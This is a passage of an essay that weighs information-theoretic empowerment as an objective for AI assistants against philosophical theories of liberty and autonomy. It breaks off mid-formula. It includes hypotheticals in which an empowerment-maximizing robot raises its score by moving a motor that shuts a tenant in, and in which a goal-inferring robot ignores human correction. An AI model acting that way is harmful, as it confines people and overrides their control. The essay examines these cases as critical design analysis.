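# Freedom, capability and autonomy as grounds for AI that expands people's options

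## What an empowerment-based assistant maximizes, and why freedom is offered as its justification

In artificial intelligence research, empowerment measures how much control a person, animal or machine has over what happens next. Some researchers propose building assistants, including robots and language models, that act to increase the empowerment of the people they serve instead of working out what those people want and supplying it. The proposal relies on an old idea from political philosophy, that freedom is good and that having more options makes a person freer, though philosophers dispute both claims.

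Goal-agnostic assistance is help that does not rely on a guess about what a person currently wants. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, give the example of a person trying to walk down a hallway blocked by heavy boxes. A robot would need to know the person's destination to carry them there, but it can push the boxes aside without knowing it. They design an assistant that clears the path in this way. In their second example, a person facing four doors wants to go through door C, and a robot that tries to guess the goal mistakenly chooses door B. A robot that aims at empowerment opens both B and C, because each lets the person get somewhere new. It leaves A shut because the person could not fit through it, and D shut because it leads to the same place as C.

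### The alternative: inferring the goal

The main rival is the assistance game, which *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes as having two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which is determined by the human's preferences, but only the human knows those preferences. The robot starts with a probability for each thing the human might want, revises the probabilities as it observes what the human does, and acts on them. A better-informed robot obtains more reward for both players, so the human has a reason to teach it. In one of the paper's examples, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either ninety of one or fifty of each. A person who values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48 would make two paperclips if working alone. A robot that had no prior idea of the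 person's tastes, and assumed the person was choosing as if alone, would respond by making ninety paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each to signal near-indifference, and the robot interprets this correctly, it makes fifty of each, worth 50.

All of this depends on the guess about what the human wants. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) gives a small case in which the guess is wrong and the human cannot correct it. A human and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes, and the robot's software assumes that the human places each block as if working alone. At the critical moment, placing a block on the side is the only good move toward the shape the human wants, but it is also one of two equally good moves toward the other shape. Seeing that move therefore only doubles the robot's odds on the right shape. If the robot started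 out more than two-thirds confident in the wrong shape, it still assigns that shape the higher probability and completes it whatever the human does.

Lazarski and Fisac's remedy, though, is a robot that reads human signals better, and goal inference has long since moved beyond toy problems. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scales assistance games to about 10^400 possible goals, and *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adapts them to language-model assistants. Du and colleagues themselves found inference the better method when the list of candidate goals is short and contains the right one. The difficulty of guessing goals is therefore becoming a weaker reason for goal-agnostic help. Freedom might be a reason that holds even when goals are guessed perfectly, because a robot that knew exactly where the person in the hallway wanted to go could still either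 carry the person there or clear the path.

### Control, in bits

The measure is older than the assistants. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, proposed it as a general account of what might guide an organism when no more specific drive does. A bacterium surrounded by sugar, a chimpanzee of high rank and a person with money in the bank have something in common, they observed: each has more options than it would otherwise. To put a number on this they borrowed from information theory and treated the world as a communication channel. The agent's actions are the messages going in, and the later state of the world, as far as the agent can perceive it, is what comes out. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, meaning the most information, in bits, that a person's actions can carry into later states of the world:

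E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S | s), where I(A; S | s) = H(S | s) − H(S | A, s)

Here s is the present situation, A is an action or a sequence of actions, and S is the state of the world afterward. H stands for entropy, which is uncertainty measured in bits. H(S | s) is the uncertainty of an observer who knows the present situation but not what the person will do. H(S | A, s) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer learns the actions. The difference, I, is the mutual information between actions and outcomes. It is large only when the outcomes vary a lot and the person's actions determine which one occurs.

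The maximum is taken over p(a), a rule for how often to try each action. The calculation uses whichever rule makes the mutual information largest, whether or not anyone behaves that way. Klyubin and colleagues suggest picturing the agent with its controller removed, so that only the body is left to study. Empowerment therefore describes what a person could do from their current situation, whatever their habits.

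A person in a corridor can reach any of four rooms without fail. If they choose evenly among the rooms, an observer who does not know the choice faces log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty, the equivalent of two yes-or-no questions, while one who knows it faces none. The difference is 2 bits, the most that any mix of actions can give. Eight rooms give log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and a single room gives 0 because everything the person does leads to the same result. Each doubling of the rooms adds one bit, so an extra room adds less when there are already many. The second room adds a full bit and the 101st adds about 0.014.

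Empowerment falls sharply when choices are unreliable. Suppose there are two rooms, and one time in ten the person ends up in the wrong one. If they choose each room equally often, the uncertainty about the outcome is still 1 bit, but knowing their choice leaves −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, of that uncertainty. The empowerment is therefore only about 0.53 bits, so a 10% error rate removes nearly half of it. For the same reason, a few reliable options can give more empowerment than a larger number of unreliable ones. Three certain rooms give 1.58 bits, while four rooms with a one-in-ten chance of landing in one of the other three at random give 1.37.

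Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, note that in a deterministic environment, where the same action in the same situation always has the same result, empowerment equals the logarithm of the number of distinguishable trajectories, or the different courses events could take.

Several recent assistants maximize something slightly different. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues (2024) drop the maximum and compute the mutual information for how the person actually behaves, which they call effective empowerment. They do this because observation supplies samples of what people do, but not of everything they might do. Someone who can reliably reach two rooms, but goes to the same one nine times out of ten, has 1 bit of empowerment and about 0.47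 bits of effective empowerment. If they never visit the other room, their effective empowerment is zero. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) illustrate effective empowerment with two agents in separate locked rooms, one of whom has a key, and say that the key-holder scores higher even without choosing to leave. That is true of the maximum, but under the formula they go on to use, a key adds nothing if its owner never uses it.

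### What the appeal to freedom could mean

For Du and colleagues, the attraction is that agents can assist people "without inferring their goals or limiting their autonomy". Other designers give similar reasons. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed that robots act to preserve and raise the empowerment of the humans around them, as a workable substitute for Isaac Asimov's fictional rules of robot conduct. They quote the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster's maxim, "I shall act always so as to increase the total number of choices." Myers and colleagues compare a good assistant to a good parent, who equips a child to make decisions rather than prescribing the best outcome. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, hold that one can defend a duty to empower others by appeal to consequences, moral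 duty or good character. For the argument from consequences, they cite the economist Amartya Sen, whose capability approach judges people's lives by what they are able to do and be.

Autonomy, choice and ability are different things. An option set is the set of alternatives from which a person can choose; economists also call it an opportunity set. Negative liberty is the absence of obstacles, usually ones created by other people. Positive liberty is control over one's own life, or self-mastery. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin made both terms famous in a 1958 essay. Autonomy, which is closely related to positive liberty, means governing one's life by one's own aims.

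The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) distinguishes negative from positive liberty with the example of a driver who turns left and then right through empty streets. Nobody is in the way, so the driver has complete negative liberty. But the driver is addicted to cigarettes, is racing to the tobacco shop before it closes, and will probably miss a train to a far more important appointment. The driver wants to be rid of the craving but cannot overcome it. An assistant that opened more streets would give the driver more options without reducing the craving.

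So "freedom justifies empowerment" could mean at least four things, and each needs its own defence.

One argument is that freedom is valuable in itself, so a person with more of it is better off in that respect even if they never use the extra. Some liberal philosophers hold this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Others, including Ronald Dworkin and John Rawls in his later work, treat "maximal liberty" as shorthand for a list of particular liberties chosen on the basis of other values. If freedom is valuable in itself and consists in having options, that readily supports maximizing people's options, but if Dworkin is right, there is no reason to care how much freedom people have in total.

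A more modest claim is that options help people pursue goals the assistant does not know. This claim needs no premise about the value of freedom, and it is the one engineers have come closest to proving. Myers and colleagues show that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment sets a lower bound on the average reward that people obtain. The proof assumes that people's possible goals cover the states of the world evenly, but real goals do not. Most people want to reach the kitchen far more often than the boiler cupboard. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to programming. Their assistant writes the predictable code and stops where the programmer has a real decision to make. They describe empowerment as a proxy for the person's reward. Better goal inference would weaken this justification but not remove it, because, as Heitzig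 and Potham stress, goals change, and no one can infer a goal that a person has not yet formed.

Expanding options might also protect people whose wants have shrunk. If freedom were the ability to do what one wants, a person could become freer by wanting less, and a perfectly contented slave would be perfectly free, which most people find absurd. An assistant that infers wants and satisfies them has this problem, because someone who has given up on leaving the house gives no sign of wanting the door open. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preference" for a want that has shrunk or changed to fit what a person can get. Satisfaction seems to be a poor guide with present-day chatbots too. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, found that users gave higher approval to the conversations with more potential to disempower them. Empowerment in the original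 sense is lower when a door is locked, however anyone feels about it. Effective empowerment doesn't reliably reflect the lock, because once a person has stopped trying the door, unlocking it leaves the measure unchanged. Assistants that rely on the effective version therefore offer little of this protection.

The last claim is that providing options respects self-rule. Self-rule distinguishes clearing the hallway from carrying the person down it, and it seems to be what Du and colleagues mean by autonomy. But it concerns who decides, not how many options there are. A smoker who asks a friend to hide the car keys so they can't drive to buy cigarettes is governing their own life by removing an option. An assistant that maximized the smoker's empowerment would have a reason to give the keys back.

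Another difficulty is that empowerment, which is measured in bits, doesn't account for how much the outcomes matter. Salge and Polani remark that an agent maximizing its own empowerment might prefer a spot beside a cliff because jumping off is one more thing it could do, even though it would not jump. A fence along the edge would lower its empowerment. John Locke, writing in the seventeenth century, thought such a fence did not reduce liberty, since it "hedges us in only from bogs and precipices". Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove more generally that an assistant that maximizes empowerment can rank an interface with broad influence over things irrelevant to any goal above one that lets the person attain every goal they might hold. By this measure, a choice among eight empty storerooms is worth 3 bits, while a choice among a kitchen, a bedroom, a bathroom and a way out to the street is worth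 2. Do the philosophical accounts of freedom support making the option set as large as possible, or do they imply that only some options matter, and matter unequally, depending on what people have reason to value?

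## From 1958: whether lacking an ability is lacking freedom

The boxes in Du and colleagues' hallway example might have fallen from a shelf, or a landlord might have stacked them there to keep a tenant in. The tenant is stuck either way, and a robot that pushes the boxes aside helps equally. *Two Concepts of Liberty* (Berlin, 1958) defends a view on which the tenant loses freedom only if the landlord stacked the boxes.

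Berlin distinguished negative from positive liberty. Negative liberty is the extent to which a person can act without interference from other people, while positive liberty concerns who or what controls the person's life. A person can have a lot of negative liberty but little positive liberty, since a liberal-minded despot could leave his subjects alone in nearly everything and still give them no say in how he rules. Berlin distrusted positive liberty mainly because rulers had coerced people in the name of their "real" selves.

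In his question about area, Berlin was asking how much room other people leave a person. Empowerment looks like an answer because it measures how much room a person has, but that also depends on what the person is able to do, and Berlin wrote that "mere incapacity to attain a goal is not lack of political freedom." In his examples, someone who can't jump ten feet into the air, read because of blindness, or follow the darker pages of Hegel is not to that degree enslaved or coerced.

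Poverty was an awkward case because a person too poor to buy a loaf of bread or go to court seems no freer to do so than if the law forbade it. Berlin answered that it depends on why the person is poor. Poverty is an inability, like lameness, unless other people's arrangements keep the person from having enough money. In that case it is a lack of freedom, even if nobody intended the result. So two people who agree on everything a poor person can and can't do may still disagree about how free that person is, because they explain the poverty with different economic theories.

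Berlin still thought inabilities mattered. An Egyptian peasant, he said, needs clothes or medicine before personal liberty and more than it. But he wanted to distinguish liberty from other goods so that people could see when they were trading one for another. A society may be right to give up some liberty to relieve misery, but it still loses liberty, and calling the gain a different kind of freedom hides the loss.

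Berlin wrote in a footnote that the extent of negative liberty depends on how many possibilities are open, how easy each is to realize, how much each matters to the person's plan of life, how much the surrounding society values it, and how far deliberate human acts open or close it. Empowerment reflects the number of possibilities and, because it is sensitive to unreliable actions, part of their difficulty. It leaves out the other three factors, including the role of human acts.

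### One relation with three places

The American philosopher Gerald MacCallum thought it was a mistake to divide liberty into two kinds. In *Negative and Positive Freedom*, MacCallum (1967) argued that freedom is always a relation between three things: an agent x is free from a constraint y to do or become z. People often leave one of the three unsaid. "Smith is free to leave the country" usually means that no law stops Smith from going. But Smith may have promised someone he would stay, have a job that keeps him there, or lack the fare, and whether the sentence is misleading depends on which of these count as constraints.

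If MacCallum is right, the philosophers on Berlin's two sides share a concept of freedom but disagree about who is free, from what, and to do what. Some call the smoker driving to the tobacco shop free because they are thinking of the whole person, whom no roadblock stops from taking any turning. Others are thinking of the driver's reflective self, and they call the driver unfree because the craving will make the driver miss an appointment.

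Empowerment fits the same form. The agent is the assistant's designers' model of the human, which consists of the actions the person can take and the differences they can perceive. The constraint is anything that weakens the person's control, whatever its source, because the only facts about the world in the formula are the probabilities of each later state given the present situation and the person's action. A wall, an illness, a police officer and a faulty door handle all enter the calculation by changing those probabilities. The end is every distinguishable state, whether the person is in a storeroom or a kitchen.

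The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on liberty, which Ian Carter and Ilkin Huseynli revised in June 2026, uses the example of a person who can't get out of a house to show why the source of a constraint matters. In one version, somebody else has locked the door. In another, a snowdrift has blocked it from outside. In a third, the person locked it from the inside and destroyed the key. Suppose the person could otherwise reach any of four rooms and four places outdoors without fail. Being shut in cuts the destinations from eight to four, and empowerment from 3 bits to 2, in every version, but Berlin would find a loss of liberty only where somebody else locked the door.

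MacCallum's scheme doesn't settle who is right, but it shows that the argument has to be about why a human-made obstacle should count when a snowdrift does not. He also sketched a reply for those who see no reason to distinguish them. If the concern is how policies can relieve misery, what matters is whether people can remove a difficulty, and at what cost, regardless of whether they created it. He thought this position deserved a close look, and it fits an assistant rather well. A robot choosing what to move out of a hallway compares the results of the actions open to it, and an obstacle it can't affect will be there whichever action it picks. A robot that maximizes empowerment therefore already sorts obstacles by whether it can remove them, though the formula has no term for the cost of removing them.

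### Whose doing the obstacle is

Most philosophers who define liberty negatively agree with Berlin that only other people can make a person unfree, but they disagree about what those people must have done to make the person unfree.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Felix Oppenheim, Hillel Steiner and Matthew Kramer take a causal view, on which a person is unfree to do something whenever someone else's action caused the inability to do it. One attraction of this view is that it requires no prior moral judgment, so people with opposed politics can agree on who is unfree. David Miller and Kristján Kristjánsson take a moral responsibility view, on which whoever created the obstacle must also be morally responsible for the inability. Suppose a man parks a well-maintained van on a slope, the brakes fail without warning, and the van rolls against his neighbour's front door, trapping her inside.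 On the causal view she is unfree, because his parking helped cause her confinement, but on the responsibility view she may be merely unlucky. The economist Friedrich Hayek had a stricter view than either and counted only deliberate coercion as a loss of freedom, so a recession could remove most of a person's options without making them less free.

These philosophers also disagree about failures to act. Oppenheim, Steiner and Kramer say that a passer-by who could easily clear the snow from the door but doesn't bother has not made anyone unfree. Miller and Kristjánsson say that some omissions do make people unfree, particularly those for which we can hold someone responsible. If they are right, someone who owns a machine that could clear the snow in a minute but leaves it idle might be depriving the person inside of liberty, not just withholding a favour.

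Huseynli has recently proposed a way to reconcile the causal and responsibility views. If being responsible for an obstacle means only that others may ask you to answer for it, without implying blame, then people are arguably responsible for every obstacle their actions cause, and the two views pick out the same cases. The 2026 revision, which he co-wrote, reports this as a suggestion. Even if it succeeds, it settles a dispute only among people who already agree that natural obstacles such as snow, for which nobody is answerable, do not make anyone unfree.

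Lawrence Crocker, G. A. Cohen, Amartya Sen and Philippe Van Parijs treat any inability as a lack of freedom, whatever its source. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they do so mainly because they suspect that the line between unfreedom and inability has no principled basis and makes inabilities look less serious than they are. Kramer's position is between theirs and Berlin's. He identifies freedom with ability but calls people unfree only when others prevent them from doing what they could otherwise have done. On his view, someone trapped behind a snowdrift is neither free nor unfree to leave. Steiner allows no such middle category and would call the person free to leave, because nobody is preventing it.

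| Why the person can't leave the house | Steiner | Kramer | Any inability counts | Empowerment lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else locked the door | unfree | unfree | unfree | 1 bit |
| Snow blocked the door | free | neither | unfree | 1 bit |
| The person locked it and destroyed the key | free | neither | unfree | 1 bit |

Only the view that any inability counts as a lack of freedom matches empowerment in every row. Huseynli argues against that view in *Bivalent Social Freedom*, a 2024 doctoral dissertation. Drawing on the philosopher Peter Morriss, he observes that ability relates two things, a person and an action, while freedom also involves a third, the obstacle. Saying that a woman can't climb Mount Everest leaves open whether she is afraid of heights, has no legs, or has somebody standing in her way. English has a special word, "unfree", for being unable to do something because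 of other people, but none for being unable to climb because of a fear of heights. Huseynli infers that there must be some point in singling out the cases where other people are the cause.

As an argument about words, this is weaker than it looks. People also speak of freedom from hunger, fear and disease. MacCallum took "freedom from hunger" to mean the absence of agricultural, economic and political conditions that keep people hungry despite their efforts to eat. Other people cause some of those conditions, but an agricultural condition can also be natural, such as a drought. Even if usage did favour Huseynli, it would show that speakers care about interference, and they could care just as much about natural obstacles such as snow.

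### Cohen on money

Much of what stops people from doing things is neither a jailer nor a snowdrift but a price. Cohen, a socialist who had been Berlin's pupil and friend, thought that Berlin had put prices on the wrong side of the line. Cohen, in *Freedom and Money*, an essay of 2001, set out the argument he wanted to defeat in five steps:

1. Interference by other people reduces freedom, but a lack of means does not.
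2. To lack money is to lack means, and not to suffer interference.
3. So poverty is not a lack of freedom.
4. The primary task of government is to protect freedom.
5. So relieving poverty is no part of the primary task of government.

Berlin cared about the poor and rejected the conclusion, but on Cohen's reading he accepted the argument as far as step 3. Those who count every inability as a lack of freedom deny step 1. Cohen did not challenge step 1, because he wanted to argue from premises his opponents accepted, and instead denied step 2.

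His example is an able-bodied woman who can't afford to visit her sister in Glasgow. She can walk to the platform, but if she gets on the train, the conductor will put her off it. If she walks out of a department store with a sweater she hasn't paid for, someone will stop her and take it back. Paying normally prevents this interference. So a person without money is exposed to interference that a person with money can avoid, and by step 1 that is a lack of freedom.

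To make the point clearer, Cohen imagined a society with no money in which the state owns everything. Each citizen holds tickets listing what they may do, and armed force stops anyone who tries to do something else. A woman whose tickets don't include a trip to Glasgow is plainly not free to go there. Cohen argued that a sum of money works like a very general ticket that permits any of a huge number of combinations of actions. The analogy is imperfect because owners may refuse to sell things or may give them away. But they seldom do either, and the remote chance of a free train ride adds little to the woman's freedom.

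Berlin disagrees with this in a late statement that Cohen quotes. He said that a poor man is free to rent a room in an expensive hotel but lacks the means to use that freedom. If a man-made economic system kept the man from earning more, Berlin said, it took away his freedom to earn money, not his freedom to rent the room. That seems wrong about the room, because the hotel would treat him the same way the woman is treated on the train, no matter why he is poor.

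A more serious objection is that a guard who takes back the sweater reduces nobody's freedom, because the sweater belongs to the store and the woman has no right to it. Cohen thought this contradicted ordinary language, in which a police officer who arrests a trespasser makes the trespasser unfree, justifiably or not. He also pointed out that if only wrongful interference reduces freedom, nobody can tell who is free until they have settled who rightfully owns what, so nobody can defend private property on the ground that it protects freedom. That is a good reply to people who defend property in that way, but someone who believes in property rights for other reasons can keep the definition and give up the claim that property protects freedom.

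Cohen's result partly supports the case for empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues had counted money in the bank as a source of options, and if Cohen is right, much of the control that money brings is liberty in Berlin's own sense. But Cohen's argument depends on the whole purpose of money being to remove other people's interference, which is not true of muscles. It therefore doesn't challenge Berlin's view that illness, blindness and snow can limit what people are able to do without reducing their liberty.

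In an addendum published after his death, Cohen tried to show that lacking means is itself a lack of freedom. As Vallentyne's review of *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice, and Other Essays in Political Philosophy* summarizes the argument, a gang blocking a path does not restrict someone who is far stronger than they are or has a private security team. Interference restricts only people who lack the means to overcome it, so a lack of means is part of every restriction. Vallentyne calls this correct and important, and measured by empowerment, the weak walker does lose a lot while the strong one loses nothing. But it doesn't follow that every lack of means is a restriction. Cohen also made that broader claim, saying that losing a car or one's legs reduces freedom even when nobody is disposed to interfere. Vallentyne agrees that there is more to freedom than negative freedom, but adds that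 justice might still be concerned only with negative freedom.

### A landslide and a jailer

Huseynli compares two drivers, one stopped by workers blocking the road and the other by a landslide. He says there seems to be a morally relevant difference, and replacing the workers with a jailer makes it starker. But if the jailer and the landslide close off the same destinations, the loss of options, measured in bits, is the same.

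Empowerment counts natural obstacles and human interference alike. This is hard to call a fault when the question is whom to rescue, because people trapped by a landslide need help even if nobody has restricted their liberty. It becomes a problem when the assistant itself could confine someone. Suppose a tenant in a block of flats can reach eight places, four of them outside the building. The lift is broken, and the only motor that could repair it is the one that opens the street door. A robot that moves the motor to the lift opens up twelve more rooms upstairs but shuts the tenant in. The tenant can now reach sixteen places, so empowerment has risen from 3 bits to 4. Although the robot is not a person, people built it and set it going, and on the causal view they have made the tenant unfree to go out. An assistant that maximizes empowerment can offset its own interference by clearing natural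 obstacles, which is exactly the kind of hidden trade Berlin warned about.

Interference can also be wrong without reducing a person's empowerment at all. Cohen imagined that he would never have the money or the wish to visit Australia, and said he would still be insulted if a state forbade him to go. Likewise, locking the door on someone who is permanently paralysed leaves their empowerment unchanged, so an assistant that cared only about empowerment would have no reason not to lock it. Cohen explained the wrong in terms of dignity rather than freedom as such. The 2026 revision reports that Morriss, Huseynli and others instead think freedom has "ability-independent" value, because respecting people includes not constraining them.

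The Stanford Encyclopedia gives two conditions under which a measure of available options is clearly a measure of negative liberty in Berlin's sense. It must count only obstacles that other agents create, and it must weigh options without regard to their value. Of the theorists it surveys, only Steiner explicitly accepts both conditions, while Sen rejects both. Empowerment meets the condition about value but fails the one about obstacles, so it is better described as a measure of ability. Its designers may still call it freedom, and Sen, Cohen and Van Parijs take a similar view. But the claim that people owe one another non-interference gives nobody a reason to remove natural obstacles such as snow, so the value of ability needs a separate argument.

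The economist Frank Knight insisted that a shopper without money lacks power, not freedom, yet he also complained that freedom to act is meaningless without the means to act. In *Freedom of Choice*, Sen (1987) allowed that it might not matter whether such power is called freedom, provided it got the importance it deserved. But he thought it unfair to define freedom narrowly and then draw on the appeal that the word has in its broad sense. Designers of assistants can make the opposite mistake by measuring what people are able to do and then drawing on the appeal that freedom has in the sense of non-interference.

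Sen's evidence that ability matters came from famines. In many major modern famines, food was relatively plentiful, and landless labourers, herders and fishermen starved because they had lost the ability to obtain it, although nobody had violated their negative freedom. He also thought that deliberate violations might deserve special weight even where people's overall abilities are much the same, a distinction that is lost when ability is reduced to a single number. He named particular abilities, such as being well nourished, avoiding preventable illness and moving about freely. Death from starvation would reduce a labourer's empowerment to zero, but until then an assistant could add three bits to it by opening up eight times as many places to go, without making the labourer any less hungry.

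## From the 1970s: having options versus governing oneself

The smoker driving to the tobacco shop can take any street but isn't in charge of where the car goes. Charles Taylor, a Canadian philosopher whose mentors included Berlin, discussed this kind of case in a 1979 essay, later reprinted as *What's wrong with negative liberty* (1985).

Taylor distinguished two ways of thinking about freedom. On an opportunity concept, freedom is what a person could do, whether or not they ever do it. On an exercise concept, freedom is actually directing one's life, so people are free only to the extent that they have shaped their lives themselves. Positive liberty needs an exercise concept, while negative liberty can rest on an opportunity concept. In the strictest version of negative liberty, which goes back to Thomas Hobbes, only external obstacles limit freedom. Taylor thought many liberals had retreated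 to this version because it looked safe, since no dictator could then claim to have freed people by reforming their desires.

Empowerment is about as pure an opportunity concept as possible. It does not depend on the agent's controller. The driver's craving is part of that controller, so curing the craving would not change the driver's empowerment.

### Traffic lights in Tirana

Taylor began with external obstacles, where the strict view ought to be strongest. A new traffic light near someone's home sometimes makes them stop, which may be a nuisance, but hardly anyone would call it a loss of liberty. A law against practising their religion would be a serious loss of liberty. On the strict view, both are external obstacles that differ only in how many actions they block.

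Charles Taylor compared London with communist Albania, which had banned religion but had few traffic lights in its capital, Tirana. Londoners could worship as they liked, but they had to stop at lights every day. Since only a minority of people worship in public, perhaps once a week, the lights probably blocked more actions in London than the ban did in Albania. By that count, someone could defend Albania as the freer country. Taylor thought this was absurd because religion matters more to people than driving through a junction without stopping. Barry (2019), in *Charles Taylor on Ethics and Liberty*, quotes Taylor's conclusion that applying even the negative notion of freedom "requires a background conception of what is significant".

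Someone who measures freedom by counting options can reply that Taylor counted badly. Albania's government also restricted speech, travel and much else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Ian Carter would count combinations of actions instead of single ones. A worshipper who faces prison for praying cannot carry out any plan that includes both praying and being at home the next day, while a driver at a red light loses very little.

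Empowerment can get Taylor's case right too. Suppose a driver can reach eight places within an hour, one of them a church. A red light delays the driver by a minute but leaves all eight within reach, so empowerment stays at 3 bits. A law that closes the church leaves seven, and empowerment falls to log₂ 7, or about 2.81 bits. But a law that closed the car wash instead would also reduce empowerment by 0.19 bits. The ranking of the light and the ban also depends on the time horizon. Over one minute, the red light might take away all the driver's options, while closing a church ten minutes away would have no effect.

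If an obstacle matters because of what it blocks, people need some way to rank their purposes. Taylor argued that they don't do this only by how strongly they feel each one. For example, fear of public speaking might keep one person out of a career they would find fulfilling, and spite might lead another to keep damaging an important relationship. Both people may experience the feeling as an obstacle and be glad to lose it, so some obstacles to freedom are internal.

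The last step in Taylor's argument is the most disputed. Fear and spite involve judgments, for instance that an audience is dangerous or that a partner deserves to be hurt, and such judgments can be false. So a person can be wrong about which of their feelings are obstacles and which of their purposes matter. Taylor concluded that people are not the final authority on whether they are free. His extreme example was the cult leader Charles Manson. If Manson had overcome a last hesitation about sending his followers to kill, few people would say he had become freer in the way that someone who overcomes spite does. This example is less convincing than stage fright, because a critic can say that Manson was both free and evil.

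Eric Nelson questioned in 2005 whether the two concepts are distinct. If nothing stops a person from doing something, including any contrary desire of their own, then they do it. So directing one's life might just be what happens when every obstacle is gone, including internal ones. Even if Nelson is right, empowerment comes no closer to measuring self-government, because removing the controller from the calculation keeps the driver's craving from affecting the result but leaves the driver with the craving.

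### Berlin's higher self

Berlin had described in 1958 how talk of internal obstacles could end up justifying coercion. People who want to be their own masters notice that they can be slaves to their passions as well as to other people. They begin to think of themselves as two selves, a higher one that reasons about the long run and a lower one that needs discipline. Somebody else then claims to know better than they do what their higher selves want. Some go further and identify the higher self with a church, a race or a state. A ruler can then "ignore the actual wishes of men or societies" and still claim to be liberating them.

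Berlin did not rule out coercing people for their own good, and he allowed that it might benefit them and even enlarge their liberty. But he rejected the argument that their real selves have already agreed, so they aren't being coerced. He called it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what a person would choose if they were different with what they actually choose.

Taylor answered that when a person is wrong about their own purposes, it doesn't follow that anyone else is right. Friends who know someone well can give advice, but people find fulfilment in such different ways that no official doctrine could put everyone on the right path. This is a good reply to a government but a weaker one to an assistant that has read twenty years of someone's messages, because it depends on the authorities not knowing enough about individuals. Berlin's objection applies however well the assistant predicts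 what its user would choose on reflection, because the user has not yet chosen it.

An assistant that maximizes empowerment avoids this slope because it doesn't try to determine which of its user's desires are the real ones. That is a considerable advantage over an assistant that tries to infer what its user would want if wiser. But it also means an empowerment-maximizing assistant can't distinguish the smoker from someone out for a pleasant drive.

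### Endorsing a desire, and how it was formed

Several philosophers wanted to explain how the smoker could be unfree without letting anyone else decide what the smoker should want. Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that people have second-order desires, or desires about their own desires, which Krook (2025) summarizes in *When Autonomy Breaks* as "what we want to want". The smoker wants a cigarette but wants not to act on that desire, and so fails to meet their own standard. Frankfurt contrasted this with a willing addict, who is delighted to be addicted and would try to restore the craving if it faded. Frankfurt thought this addict takes the drug of his own free will, although he couldn't have refused it.

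But people may endorse a desire because they have been manipulated. Gerald Dworkin therefore added that whatever leads people to identify with their desires must not make that identification alien to them. Critics replied that "identify" is vague. They also saw a regress. If a desire is a person's own only because a higher desire endorses it, something must make the higher desire the person's own too.

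Christman (1991), in *Liberalism and Individual Positive Freedom*, turned from the structure of a person's desires at one moment to their history. He imagined a woman whose culture has fiercely taught her that women should be nothing but humble companions to their husbands, however abusive the husbands are. She moves to a country full of opportunities for women, and her husband tells her she may leave whenever she likes. She doesn't want to. No obstacle remains except her own desires, and Christman thought she was unfree because her upbringing had never let her reflect on those desires in the light of reasonable alternatives. On his account, a person is autonomous in having a desire if:

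1. the person was in a position to reflect on how the desire developed;
2. they did not resist that development, or would not have resisted it if they had paid attention to it;
3. nothing that inhibits reflection, such as drugs or emotional stress, explains the lack of resistance, unless they autonomously chose to be exposed to it;
4. the reflection and the resulting desires are minimally rational by the person's own lights.

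The third condition is meant to stop the regress by requiring only that certain influences be absent, not that the person make another choice at a higher level. The conditions are oddly demanding in places. Under them, Christman's desire to sleep when he would rather keep working is not autonomous, because understanding his tiredness would not let him resist it.

None of the conditions concerns what the person wants. Another woman could want the same subservient life and be autonomous, if she came to want it after weighing other reasonable options that were really open to her. The conditions also imply that forcing the first woman to leave her husband would not make her freer, which answers Berlin. But a thorough enough upbringing might produce someone who examines it carefully and approves of it. To call her unfree, Christman has to show that the upbringing inhibited her reflection, which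 is hard to do without relying on the fact that she approves of something most of his readers don't.

Relational theorists of autonomy, many of them feminist philosophers, object that the procedural accounts focus on a person's reflection and desires and neglect her relationships. Marina Oshana argued in the late 1990s that a person controlled by others is not autonomous, even if she reflected carefully before accepting the arrangement and still endorses it. For Oshana, autonomy depends partly on a person's standing among other people, so her desires alone cannot establish that she is autonomous. Christman objected, in terms close to Berlin's worry, that such a view builds an ideal of equal relationships into the definition of autonomy and so lets other people overrule those who sincerely want to live differently.

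A milder relational critique holds only that other people shape everyone's values. Christman's later work, up to 2025, accepts this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the difficulty is then to distinguish ordinary social influence from oppressive influence, which may be neither coercive nor intentional. For example, an institution can stigmatize some ways of living and so push people toward others. The procedural account also leaves room for a good deal of government intervention. A state that wanted people to form their desires well might tax them to subsidize a greater variety of activities, and some liberals object that this spends people's money in ways they would not have chosen.

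### More options and less deciding

Suppose a woman can arrange eight different kinds of evening by herself. With an assistant that can book, translate and negotiate for her, she can arrange 64, so her empowerment rises from 3 bits to 6. At first she looks through the possibilities, but after a few months she taps "yes" to whatever the assistant suggests and no longer asks herself what she would like to do.

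Her empowerment is still 6 bits, because it depends on what she could do. One might expect effective empowerment to fall, since it is computed from how she actually behaves. Its formula, written out in full, is

I(A; S | s) = Σ p(a | s) p(s′ | a, s) log₂ [ p(s′ | a, s) / p(s′ | s) ]

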